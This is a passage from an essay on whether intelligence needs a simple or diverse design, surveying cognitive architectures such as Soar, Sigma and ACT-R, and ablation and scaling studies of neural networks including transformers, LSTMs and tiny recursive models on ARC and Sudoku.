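Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw made an early attempt at a uniform design in the late 1950s. A user gives their General Problem Solver (GPS) a starting situation, a goal and a set of operators, which are actions that change one situation into another. GPS finds a difference between the current situation and the goal, then picks an operator that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator can't be applied yet, GPS sets a new goal of creating the conditions the operator needs. This method is called means-ends analysis.

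Newell and Simon illustrated it with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car has a flat battery, so the parent takes on the goal of getting a new one, and then the goal of phoning a garage to get it. The same steps could prove theorems in logic and solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

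GPS could not infer that cars reduce distance. It needed a table for each kind of problem that linked differences to operators. Without good guidance, a general search quickly becomes hopeless. If there are 10 possible actions at every step and the solution takes 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to consider. Rosenbloom's (2025) memoir, *In Search of Insight*, mentions a large university computer from around 1980 that ran fewer than two million instructions a second. Even at one sequence per instruction, that computer would have needed more than a million years to check them all. Knowledge that ruled out 8 of the 10 actions at each step would leave 2²⁰ sequences, about a million, which the computer could check in under a second at the same rate.

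General search worked on small puzzles, but harder problems required knowledge that the search method didn't provide. "Knowledge is power" became the slogan of the next period of AI, and in the 1980s companies built expert systems that applied hand-written rules to narrow jobs such as diagnosing faults.

### Writing down common sense

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat took the opposite approach to GPS. After working on Eurisko, a program meant to discover new concepts and rules of thumb on its own, he concluded that a program needs a great deal of knowledge before it can learn much. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. Its staff used a logical language that a program could reason with to enter facts too obvious to appear in most books, such as that a glass has to be upright to hold water.

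Over about four decades, Lenat's team entered some 30 million facts and rules into Cyc, which took roughly 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Cyc found some commercial and government uses. Lenat had hoped that within a decade or so it would be able to learn most things by reading for itself, but it never reached that point.

At 25 bytes each, Cyc's 30 million entries would take up 750 megabytes, nearly as much as the whole human genome and more than ten times its functional part. The comparison is loose, because a genome and a logical database encode information differently. Cyc is therefore good evidence that even a very long plan can fail to produce general intelligence. It is weaker evidence against Minsky's view, because Minsky wanted many different kinds of mechanism and most of Cyc's length was facts. Cyc did, however, acquire more than a thousand specialised reasoning procedures,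 mainly because a single general one was too slow.

### Soar, with one memory and one way to learn

Newell and two of his former students, John Laird and Rosenbloom, developed Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s to combine general search with knowledge. As Rosenbloom describes it, early Soar had one form of long-term knowledge (if-then rules), one way of making decisions, one way of learning, and one way of reflecting on its own difficulties.

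Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, explains how it works with the example of a robot that builds towers from blocks. Suppose that the tower must have a blue block at the bottom, then a green one, then a red one. At the start, the red block is on top of the blue one, and the green block is on top of a yellow one. Soar goes through a decision cycle with five phases:

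1. **Input.** A description of the blocks enters working memory, which holds the current situation and goals.
2. **Elaboration.** Every rule that matches the situation fires, many of them at once. One rule proposes moving any uncovered block from the top of another block to the table, so it fires for both the red and the green block. Other rules can evaluate these proposals, for example by rejecting any move that would take apart a finished piece of the tower.
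3. **Selection.** A fixed procedure compares the evaluations and picks one proposal.
4. **Application.** More rules work out how to carry out the chosen move.
5. **Output.** The commands go to the robot's arm.

In this case, no rule determines whether to move the red block or the green block first. Soar treats this as an impasse and opens a separate workspace, called a substate, where it runs the same cycle to choose between the two moves. It simulates moving the red block, which uncovers the blue one so that the tower can be started. It then simulates moving the green block, which leaves the blue one covered. Soar therefore chooses to move the red block first, which ends the impasse.

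Soar also learns from the episode through a process called chunking. It traces its reasoning back to find which facts about the original situation the conclusion depended on. Here, it mattered that the red block covered the next block the tower needed and the green block did not, while the yellow block's colour was irrelevant. Soar turns the relevant facts into the conditions of a new rule: if one move uncovers the next block needed and another does not, prefer the first. When a similar choice comes up again, the rule fires immediately, so there is no impasse.

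The idea for chunking came from a regularity in how people improve with practice. Newell and Rosenbloom found that a simple formula fitted practice on a wide range of tasks:

*T* = *BN*^(−α)

Here *T* is the time a task takes on the *N*th attempt, and *B* and α are constants. If *B* is 100 seconds and α is 0.5, the first attempt takes 100 seconds, the fourth takes 50 and the hundredth takes 10. A program that keeps replacing several steps with one should speed up in roughly this way. Other researchers have since disputed both the formula and this explanation.

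With these few mechanisms, Soar could carry out many different search methods depending on the knowledge it had, and it could plan without a planning module. In the 1990s, it controlled simulated military aircraft in large training exercises. Although the architecture was uniform, people had to write a long plan before it could fly these aircraft. Laird reports that the aeroplane version had more than 8,000 rules. At a guess of 200 bytes per rule, that is 1.6 megabytes, about 40 times the size of Nielsen's thousand lines of code.

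### Why Soar gained more parts

For years, Soar's developers tried to produce every kind of memory and learning with rules and chunking. They found, for example, that Soar could memorise a fact by reasoning in a way that led chunking to produce a rule for recalling it. Rosenbloom thought this was perhaps the most unexpected kind of learning that chunking made possible. But to memorise anything, Soar had to interrupt what it was doing, whereas a person can remember breakfast without having stopped to memorise it.

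According to Rosenbloom, in *Towards a New Cognitive Hourglass*, many such abilities proved feasible, but none became useful across everything Soar did. Laird eventually gave up the requirement that Soar have at most one module for each major capability. The result was Soar 9, which adds several parts to the original rule memory:

| Addition | What it does | Where its content comes from |
|---|---|---|
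| Semantic memory | Finds facts that match a partial description, favouring recently used and related ones | People load it, or the program deliberately stores facts |
| Episodic memory | Recalls past situations and what came before or after them | Soar saves a snapshot after every decision |
| Reinforcement learning | Adjusts numbers that predict how much reward an action will bring | Rewards that follow the program's actions |
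| Spatial-visual system | Holds pictures and three-dimensional scenes, and can rotate objects or test for collisions | Sensors, visual memory and imagination |

Laird gives an example that uses most of these parts. Someone asks the program to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when it last saw the sister of the person the new word names. The spatial-visual system rotates the word and recognises "MOM". Semantic memory supplies the identity of the mother's sister, and episodic memory retrieves the last meeting with her. Rules interpret the instructions and determine which memory to consult at each step.

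Some of the new parts save computation. Soar's rules take much longer to match when working memory is large, so facts the program doesn't currently need have to go somewhere else. We would expect such parts from work-bounded complexity, which measures how much a plan must supply when computation is limited. A program on a faster computer might need fewer parts. But speed doesn't explain all of them, because even a faster version of the old Soar would have had to stop what it was doing to memorise a fact.

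Soar 9 can do more than its predecessors but is still far from general intelligence. Laird rated it on 15 abilities he considers important for a humanlike mind. He gave it a clear pass on 8, including planning and operating in real time, a partial pass on 5, including language, and a fail on common sense and a sense of self. He also warned that the ratings may be generous, because a few successful examples can show that an ability exists but not that it is broad enough for every task.

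He feels that Soar most lacks the ability to "bootstrap", meaning to start from the architecture and some innate knowledge and become capable across many tasks. One Soar program, Rosie, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from a person's instructions. Rosie can't get very far without close human guidance because it can't form new abstract concepts by itself, a problem that adding memories did not solve.

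### Sigma, and uniformity one level down

Rosenbloom drew a different lesson from Soar's difficulties. By the late 1990s, he could find no way to extend Soar while keeping it simple and elegant, and he left the project feeling he had reached a dead end. About ten years later, he began a new architecture, Sigma. He accepted that Soar's original mechanisms were not enough, but he looked for more general mechanisms instead of adding more of them.

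In his earlier paper, Rosenbloom describes two attitudes, which he admits are caricatures. The physicist expects varied phenomena to emerge from a few general elements, while the biologist expects many specialised structures that work well together. Rosenbloom recommends "uniformity-first", which means assuming uniformity at the start and accepting diversity only when the evidence is overwhelming, because he thinks people who begin with many separate parts have little incentive to look for what the parts have in common.

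Even then, diversity at one level may rest on something uniform below it. Rosenbloom uses the comparison of the internet, which is shaped like an hourglass. It has many applications at the top and many kinds of cable and radio link at the bottom, but nearly everything passes through one protocol in the middle. Sigma was an attempt to find a similar narrow waist beneath the memories and learning mechanisms of a mind.

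The candidate was a type of graphical model called a factor graph, which breaks one large calculation into small connected ones. Suppose that we want to predict how muddy someone's shoes will be from five quantities: rain, use of the sprinkler, wetness of the lawn, mud on the shoes and wetness of the dog. If each has ten levels, a table of every combination has 10⁵, or 100,000, entries. But the rain and the sprinkler affect the shoes and the dog only through the lawn, so we can write

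P(rain, sprinkler, lawn, shoes, dog) = P(rain) × P(sprinkler) × P(lawn | rain, sprinkler) × P(shoes | lawn) × P(dog | lawn)

The vertical bar means "given". These five smaller tables have 10, 10, 1,000, 100 and 100 entries, or 1,220 in all. To predict the mud, the program combines the tables for rain and the sprinkler to find how wet the lawn is likely to be. It then passes this result to the table for the shoes, so it never has to list the 100,000 combinations.

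The procedure multiplies probabilities and adds up the results. If we replace the probabilities with true and false, multiplication with "and", and addition with "or", the same procedure can check which facts satisfy an if-then rule. Rosenbloom points out that factor graphs also cover standard methods for processing speech, images and other signals. That made them attractive for an architecture that had to process images and sound as well as reason.

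Rosenbloom's first attempt to run Soar's rules this way lost track of which values belonged together. If one box held a red ball and another a blue cube, and a rule looked up the colour of the object in each box, the program found two boxes, two objects and two colours, but not which colour went with which box. Keeping track of such pairings is a version of variable binding, which Marcus and colleagues listed among the cortex's possible building blocks. Rosenbloom fixed the problem by having some parts of the graph store combinations of values instead of single values. He kept the general procedure, but it needed extra structure to do something that Soar's specialised rule-matcher already did.

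Sigma achieved a lot with one long-term memory and one learning mechanism, gradient descent, which adjusts numbers little by little to reduce error. The memory could hold rules, facts and past episodes, and also run neural networks. Soar 9 had added separate modules for reinforcement learning and episodic memory, but Rosenbloom found that Sigma could do both by combining what it already had. He counts these discoveries among the strongest moments of insight in his career. But despite many attempts, he never got chunking to work in Sigma, so it can't learn new rules from experience as Soar does.

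One objection to looking for uniformity one level down is that almost anything is uniform at a low enough level. Soar 9 runs as ordinary code on ordinary chips, but that doesn't make its architecture uniform. A shared lower level shortens the plan only if people need to add little on top of it. Rosenbloom answers that factor graphs restrict how a designer can build an ability, whereas a programming language allows almost anything. This is reasonable for episodic memory, which Sigma supports with existing parts. It is less convincing overall, because some of Sigma's abilities also depend on skills and knowledge that people added above the architecture.

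In the memoir, he says he doesn't expect to work on Sigma much more himself, but he sees "significant untapped potential" in it. He still recommends looking for similarities before differences, and he says he gets little satisfaction from research without elegance. This preference for elegance explains why he kept looking for a uniform design, but it isn't evidence that minds have one.

### ACT-R and LIDA

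For years, researchers treated Soar as the standard example of a uniform architecture and ACT-R as the standard example of a diverse one. The psychologist John Anderson developed ACT-R from work that began in the 1970s, mainly to model human behaviour. Langley and colleagues describe ACT-R as having separate modules for vision, movement, goals and facts. Each module has a small buffer, and together the buffers make up ACT-R's short-term memory. If-then rules coordinate the modules by reading the buffers and changing their contents.

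When several rules match, ACT-R scores each one, adds some random noise and uses the rule with the highest score:

score = value of the goal × chance of success − cost

ACT-R chooses between methods by multiplying each method's chance of success by the value of a correct answer, then subtracting the effort the method takes. Suppose a child can answer an addition problem by recalling the answer, which works 80 per cent of the time and takes 1 unit of effort, or by counting, which works 95 per cent of the time and takes 6. If a correct answer is worth 20 units, recall scores 15 and counting 13, so the child recalls. If it is worth 40, recall scores 31 and counting 32, so the child counts. ACT-R updates its estimates of success and effort with experience, and facts become easier to retrieve with use and harder with neglect. ACT-R models have matched people's reaction times and error rates in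 many experiments.

Anderson's own unifying idea was that each mechanism is the best adaptation to the environment in which people live. As Rosenbloom observes, this gives a simple explanation for ACT-R's parts without making them uniform. A designer would still have to specify each part.

LIDA has an even more diverse set of mechanisms. Its design draws on global workspace theory, in which many unconscious processes compete for attention and the winner broadcasts its message to all the others. In an interview with Muehlhauser, *Paul Rosenbloom on Cognitive Architectures*, Rosenbloom places LIDA at the opposite extreme from AIXI because LIDA has so many distinct mechanisms. He puts Sigma towards the AIXI end, but short of the extreme, because a working program has to run fast enough to be useful.

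### A common model and its test

Soar and ACT-R started from different ideas and have become more alike. At a 2013 meeting, the ACT-R researcher Christian Lebiere listed features that a standard model of the mind might have, and people from several rival traditions agreed with him. In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom published a fuller version, now known as the Common Model of Cognition. It has five main parts: perception, action, a working memory, a long-term memory for skills and another for facts. The parts communicate almost entirely through working memory. Thought proceeds in steps of about 50 milliseconds in humans, and learning happens as a side effect of doing things.

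This agreement is less impressive because the three architectures have related origins. All three authors earned their doctorates at Carnegie Mellon, and Sigma descends from Soar. Rosenbloom acknowledges the shared background, although he and his colleagues also considered other architectures. He also notes that Sigma fits the Common Model less well than the other two, mainly because it uses knowledge to provide some functions that the model treats as separate parts of the architecture.

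In 2021, Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the Common Model against brain scans of 200 people doing seven kinds of task, including language, working memory and gambling. They matched the model's five parts to brain regions and compared its pattern of connections with six alternatives from neuroscience. In three of these, signals pass up and down a hierarchy of regions, and in the other three, one central region communicates with all the rest. The researchers estimated how activity in one region influences activity in another, then scored how well each pattern explained the data, with a penalty for complexity. The Common Model scored clearly higher than all six alternatives on every task.

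That is good evidence that the model's connections describe large-scale communication in the brain better than those of the six alternatives do. But the model specifies almost nothing about what happens inside each part. The long-term memory for facts could be one simple mechanism or fifty complicated ones, and the scans would look much the same. The test therefore supports a moderate number of cooperating systems but doesn't show how long the plan for each would be.

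### Eighty-four architectures

The famous designs are a small part of the record. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) found 195 architectures in surveys and catalogues, and they give an estimate of about 300 in total. They examined 84, of which 49 were still active. They generally included only architectures that had been implemented as programs and had at least one practical application. This excluded Minsky's Society of Mind, so the survey provides no evidence about how well his theory would have worked.

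Cognitive architectures can be sorted into three types. Symbolic ones manipulate explicit symbols with rules. Emergent ones spread their knowledge across networks of simple units, as neural networks do. Hybrid ones combine the two, and they were the most numerous type and made up most of the new designs after 2000. The prevalence of hybrids doesn't show that intelligence needs many different parts, because a symbolic program can have fifty modules and a hybrid can be as uniform as Sigma. Researchers also disagree on how to classify the best-known architectures, such as Soar and ACT-R, which are labeled symbolic in some surveys and hybrid in others.

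The 84 architectures had produced more than 900 projects. Over a third were replications of psychological experiments, and nearly a quarter were in robotics. The rest included games, language processing and models of how pilots or air traffic controllers perform. Researchers usually built a separate model for each new task, with its own settings or knowledge. One exception was an architecture called SPA, which could switch between eight unrelated tasks without any changes.

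Kotseruba and Tsotsos conclude that no architecture came close to covering even the limited set of abilities they examined. Of the 84 architectures, almost half had no vision and 19 did not learn. Their survey also shows why it is hard to tell which designs worked best. The projects rarely attempted the same tasks, only about a third of the architectures had public code, and the average project was about 15 years old, by which point its builders would find it hard to change course.

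### Connecting the architectures to language models

The survey left out deep learning because, at the time, deep learning mostly solved separate practical problems. Large language models have since supplied much of what the older architectures lacked, especially everyday knowledge and the ability to use ordinary language. Rosenbloom credits them with "awe-inspiring generality" but thinks they are dangerously incomplete, and he expects this combination to revive interest in cognitive architectures.

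Laird and his colleagues have used a language model to address Rosie's dependence on a human teacher. In work presented in 2024, a Soar program prompts the model for ways to deal with objects in a simulated room. The program collects many suggestions, tests whether it can interpret each one and carry it out with the objects present, and prompts the model to repair those that fail. It then chooses among those that pass. The program completed 77 to 94 per cent of its tasks without human supervision, and all of them when a person could approve or reject its choices.

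This hybrid can do much more for itself than Rosie could, which suggests that a lack of knowledge was a large part of the problem. This improvement doesn't show that Soar's particular parts are necessary, because another program might check the model's suggestions just as well. In 2025 Robert Wray, James Kirk and Laird identified patterns that recur in the older architectures, such as storing past episodes and checking a plan before committing to it, and found several of them in programs that engineers have built around language models. Engineers who face similar problems may well arrive at similar solutions, though many of them also know the earlier work.

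### Little compute and hand-written knowledge

Early Soar and Sigma had fairly uniform designs, while ACT-R, LIDA and Soar 9 were more diverse. None of them produced general intelligence, and all needed a great deal of help from people to do anything new. Because both kinds of design failed, the record doesn't favour either Turing's case for a simple plan or Minsky's case for a complex architecture.

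Both kinds of design also relied on knowledge written mostly by hand and used very little compute by today's standards, so their failures don't show which kind is better. Sutton goes further, arguing from AI's history that relying on hand-written knowledge was itself the mistake.

Soar's move from one memory to several is better evidence for diversity, because the people who made the change had spent years trying to avoid it. The change counts strongly against the idea that if-then rules and chunking are enough. But those were only two candidates for a simple core, and the developers judged them on slow computers, where specialised parts have an advantage. Sigma later reproduced some of Soar 9's new abilities with fewer mechanisms, so at least part of the diversity was avoidable. Sigma's failure to learn new rules suggests that some of it was necessary, at least with the mechanisms Rosenbloom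 tried.

A fair comparison would give two designs the same tasks, experience and amount of computation, then change one component at a time. Builders of cognitive architectures could rarely do this, because each architecture took years to build and had its own hand-written knowledge. Researchers can do it much more easily with neural networks, by swapping a component and retraining the whole system on the same data.

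## Experiments that vary the design of learning systems

In an ablation, engineers remove or swap one component of a neural network, retrain it on the same data with the same amount of compute and measure how much worse it gets. They can also keep the design fixed and vary the data or the compute. Researchers can't change one factor at a time like this in brains, because an injury or operation usually disturbs several things at once.

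Ablations are the most direct way to measure how much one part of a construction plan contributes, but they can only compare designs that somebody has built. The networks in these experiments are all fairly uniform, and none resembles the large collection of different mechanisms that Minsky had in mind.

### How performance grows with compute

A language model trains by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6.

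The average loss over a large amount of text falls smoothly as compute increases. A formula called a scaling law describes the fall:

*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the number of operations used in training, and *A* and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains however good the model is, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as *C* grows.

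If two designs have the same exponent, the better one saves the same proportion of compute at every size. If the exponents differ, the saving changes with size, so a modest advantage in small models can become enormous in large ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted this formula to a modern transformer and an LSTM. They set *E* at 1.9 and found exponents of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Suppose that each design has a loss 3.4 above the irreducible part, and we want to bring that excess down to 2.5. Compute has to increase by a factor of (3.4 ÷ 2.5)^(1/α):

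transformer: 1.36^(1/0.093) ≈ 27

LSTM: 1.36^(1/0.067) ≈ 98

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the starting point. To reach the new level, it needed 7.9 × 98 ÷ 27, or about 29 times as much.

### A transformer, an older transformer and an LSTM

Gundlach and colleagues trained networks with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters on the same collection of web text. Their modern transformer had the refinements standard by 2023. To make a "retro" version, they undid four kinds of refinement made since 2017. The LSTM used settings that researchers had recommended shortly before transformers appeared. For each design, the team tried eight learning rates (which control how much training adjusts the weights) at 11 sizes, to avoid handicapping any design with poor settings.

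They also changed one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The table gives the amount of compute that the older version needed to reach the same loss, relative to the newer one:

| Refinement | Compute needed without it |
|---|---|
| Rescaling a layer's activity before its main calculation instead of after | 1.87 times |
| A new way of encoding the order of words | 1.44 times |
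| A new activation function, which transforms each unit's output | 1.17 times |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09 times |
| A new schedule for lowering the learning rate | less than 1.05 times |

If these gains multiplied, the retro transformer would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Over the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. When the team compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the two measured gains were 2.7-fold and 5.9-fold, both still well below the predictions.

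Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by imagining the engine of a Model T Ford in a modern car. It would probably run worse than it did in the Model T, because the rest of the car doesn't suit it. Similarly, a network can depend heavily on a component just because engineers tuned everything else around it. Ablations can therefore make a design seem to need more separate inventions than it does. Brain injuries can mislead us for the same reason, since losing a region may do far more harm than never having had it.

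The refinements also had little effect on the exponent, which was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for the retro one. At that difference, a millionfold increase in the retro transformer's compute would not quite double the modern one's advantage. The same increase in the LSTM's compute would multiply the modern transformer's advantage over it by about 48.

### Extending the curves to 2023

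The other large gain that Gundlach and colleagues identify came from a better balance between data and model size. With a fixed amount of compute, engineers can train a large network on a little text or a smaller network on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to train a larger network. Under their rule, engineers with 100 times as much compute would make the network about 29 times as large and train it on about 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that network size and text should grow about equally, so the same increase in compute should raise each about tenfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats this change as correcting a mistake.

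Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and combined their results with estimates from other research:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the logarithm of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of data and model size | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
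| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The gains multiply, so their shares add up only on a logarithmic scale. The first two changes account for 88 per cent of the logarithm of the total gain. "Everything else" includes the later refinements and an estimated doubling from "mixture of experts", a design in which only some parts of the network process each token.

Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000 times. The reconstruction's estimate is 6.5 times lower. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small improvements might explain the difference.

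The 88 per cent figure is much less certain than the measurements on small networks. The experiments used around 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations, and the extrapolation extends to roughly 100,000 times as many. Over that range, a small error in an exponent produces a very large error in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two large changes still accounted for most of the total.

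The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM might exist. The text came in stretches of 128 tokens, and the transformer could compare words across a whole stretch, but training passed the LSTM's error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time. This is a standard way to train an LSTM, but it could explain part of the gap. The team also did not test changes in data, and its study ends before the recent growth of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards).

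Even with these doubts, the results count against the idea that any network will work if it is large enough, because initial structure matters a great deal. But they don't support a complex architecture either, because the biggest gain came from replacing one general mechanism with another. The LSTM's running memory and the transformer's comparison of words both repeat a small set of operations, and the better balance of data and size added no new component.

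A good structure is also hard to recognise in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10¹⁶ operations, all the algorithmic progress since the LSTM gives only about a 20-fold improvement. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) points out that some innovations even make small models worse and help only with more compute. The builders of early cognitive architectures had far less compute than even these small experiments use, so they could have rejected a design that would have worked well on later machines.

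### Different designs with similar results

Many other design changes make much less difference than the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues compared two procedures for adjusting a transformer's weights, AdamW and the older stochastic gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent needed 1.67 times as much compute in one test, but the two procedures had nearly the same exponent. Gundlach and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which new architectures or training procedures hardly changed the exponent, although one study of speech, like their own, found that transformers improve faster than LSTMs.

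Several newer designs, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, process text step by step with a running memory, as the LSTM did, and they have roughly matched transformers. The LSTM's problem was therefore probably its particular memory or the way people trained it, rather than reading in order.

These designs may perform alike because they all meet the same few requirements, such as using information from much earlier in the text and being easy to train at large sizes. Once a network meets them, most of its performance would come from compute and data. That would fit a simple plan well, and it resembles the finding that crows and apes solve similar problems with differently organised brains. But all these networks learn by backpropagation from the same kind of text. They might instead perform alike because they share a weakness that none of these changes removes, in which case a very different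 design could do much better.

### A brain-inspired design and its simpler successors

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, an AI company in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). Because the brain works on several timescales, they gave the model two connected modules, a slow one meant for planning and a fast one meant for detail. With 27 million parameters, HRM reportedly solved 41 per cent of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1.

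Each ARC puzzle gives a few examples of a coloured grid and a transformed version of it. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, reports that HRM scored 32 per cent on a hidden set of these puzzles and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The first score was impressive for such a small network.

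ARC Prize then took the system apart to find out which components were responsible. HRM runs its two modules several times to produce a draft answer. An outer loop feeds the result back in, so the network can refine the answer up to 16 times. The tests gave these results:

- Replacing both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by at most about 5 percentage points, although nobody had tuned the transformer's settings. HRM also used more compute, which may explain part of the difference.
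- Allowing one round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and training with eight loops instead of one doubled it.
- Training with many loops improved even the network's first draft by more than 15 points, so refinement mattered more during training than when solving a new grid.
- Leaving out the separate training puzzles, and using only the worked examples from the test puzzles, reduced the score from 41 to 31 per cent.

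The brain-inspired hierarchy therefore contributed little compared with a simple loop. The last result also shows how narrow the system was. HRM learns what to do for each puzzle's label, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose label was missing from its training.

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified the design further. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single two-layer network. It keeps the question, a current answer and a set of working notes, all stored as numbers. The network updates the notes six times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this cycle three times. The whole process can run up to 16 times.

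In tests on very hard Sudoku puzzles, TRM learned from 1,000 puzzles and solved 87.4 per cent of about 423,000 new ones, compared with 55.0 per cent for HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau then varied one part at a time:

| Version of TRM | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| One network with two layers, plus an answer and one set of notes | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the answer and the notes | 82.4% |
| Four layers, with fewer repetitions to compensate | 79.5% |
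| Seven sets of information instead of two | 77.6% |
| One set of information | 71.9% |
| Training signals through only the last steps, as in HRM | 56.5% |

Adding parts made the network perform worse, but so did merging the answer with the notes. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger versions overfitted, meaning they memorised the training puzzles instead of learning to solve new ones. Overfitting is a serious risk with only 1,000 different training puzzles, so the result may not hold for models trained on far more data.

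A year later, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found a way to merge the answer and the notes after all. Their network, STRM, has one state made up of 512 channels. After each step, every channel mixes the network's new output with its old value:

new value = (1 − *a*) × old value + *a* × new output

The rate *a* ranges from 1 to 1/49 across channels. A channel with a rate of 1 keeps only the latest output, while a channel with a rate of 1/49 changes slowly and holds traces of many earlier steps. The final answer comes only from the slower half of the channels.

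With the same number of parameters and the same compute, STRM solved 92.1 per cent of the Sudokus at its best, compared with 88.3 per cent for a retuned TRM. On mazes the two were about equal, at 94.2 and 94.5 per cent. The final Sudoku score fell from 91.2 to 55.0 per cent when Glass and colleagues removed the mixing, and to 81.9 per cent when they gave every channel the same intermediate rate.

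This result partly supports the idea behind HRM, because working on several timescales helped with Sudoku, but the benefit didn't require separate modules. One short formula sets all 512 rates from the fastest and slowest values, so the plan can specify a varied set of channels in very little space.

The ARC scores improved along with these simplifications:

| Network | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
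|---|---|---|---|
| HRM (June 2025) | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM (October 2025) | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| STRM (November 2026) | about 7 million | 50.0% | 8.3% |

These are scores on public puzzles, with two attempts at each. Glass and colleagues also cite the Universal Reasoning Model, a plain transformer run in a loop. It reached 53.8 and 16.0 per cent with one attempt, but used a larger network and longer training. The top score in the 2025 competition, which used a hidden set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, was 24.0 per cent, according to ARC Prize.

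When TRM appeared, it beat several large language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.0 and 4.9 per cent. But a system built around the much larger Grok 4 had already reached 79.6 and 29.4 per cent. Grok 4 can also hold a conversation and write programs, whereas each copy of TRM handles one kind of puzzle and relies on the same labels as HRM. The small networks show that a simple loop can replace a more elaborate design on these puzzles, but they provide little evidence about how to build a mind that can do many things.

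TRM's results also provide some evidence for specialised designs. It solved 87.4 per cent of the Sudokus when it used a fixed grid of connections between positions, but only 74.7 per cent when it used the transformer's attention mechanism, which compares positions directly. On mazes, the version with fixed connections solved none, while the version with attention solved 85.3 per cent. Neither version was better on both tasks, as the no-free-lunch theorems would lead us to expect when data are scarce. However, both used the same loop and learning procedure.

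### What counts as algorithmic progress

Researchers often measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a given level of performance requires each year. Their estimates vary widely. Ho and colleagues found that the compute required fell by a factor of about 3 a year from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a factor of about 6 a year, based on leading models' scores on many tests.

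MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025. The estimate includes improvements made after the main stage of training. A reader objected that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make later models look unusually efficient by comparison.

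Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of efficiency improvement can depend on the choice of baseline. For example, consider a series of transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Compared with ordinary transformers, they are always about twice as efficient, so the rate of improvement is zero.

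In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that much of the recent growth in AI capabilities came from better algorithms and not only from more compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He added that compute is still an important foundation for AI research.

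Anthropic knows how much compute its own models used, so this is better evidence than an outsider's guess. But it is a broad summary of a period in which many things changed at once. OpenAI's published figures have the same limitation. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that since early 2026 the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of text has fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 to 2025. The trend alone doesn't show how much better designs, better data and more compute each contributed.

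Some of the recent progress clearly came from extra training rather than a better ability to predict text. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists figures from Kaplan's article for several models:

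| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

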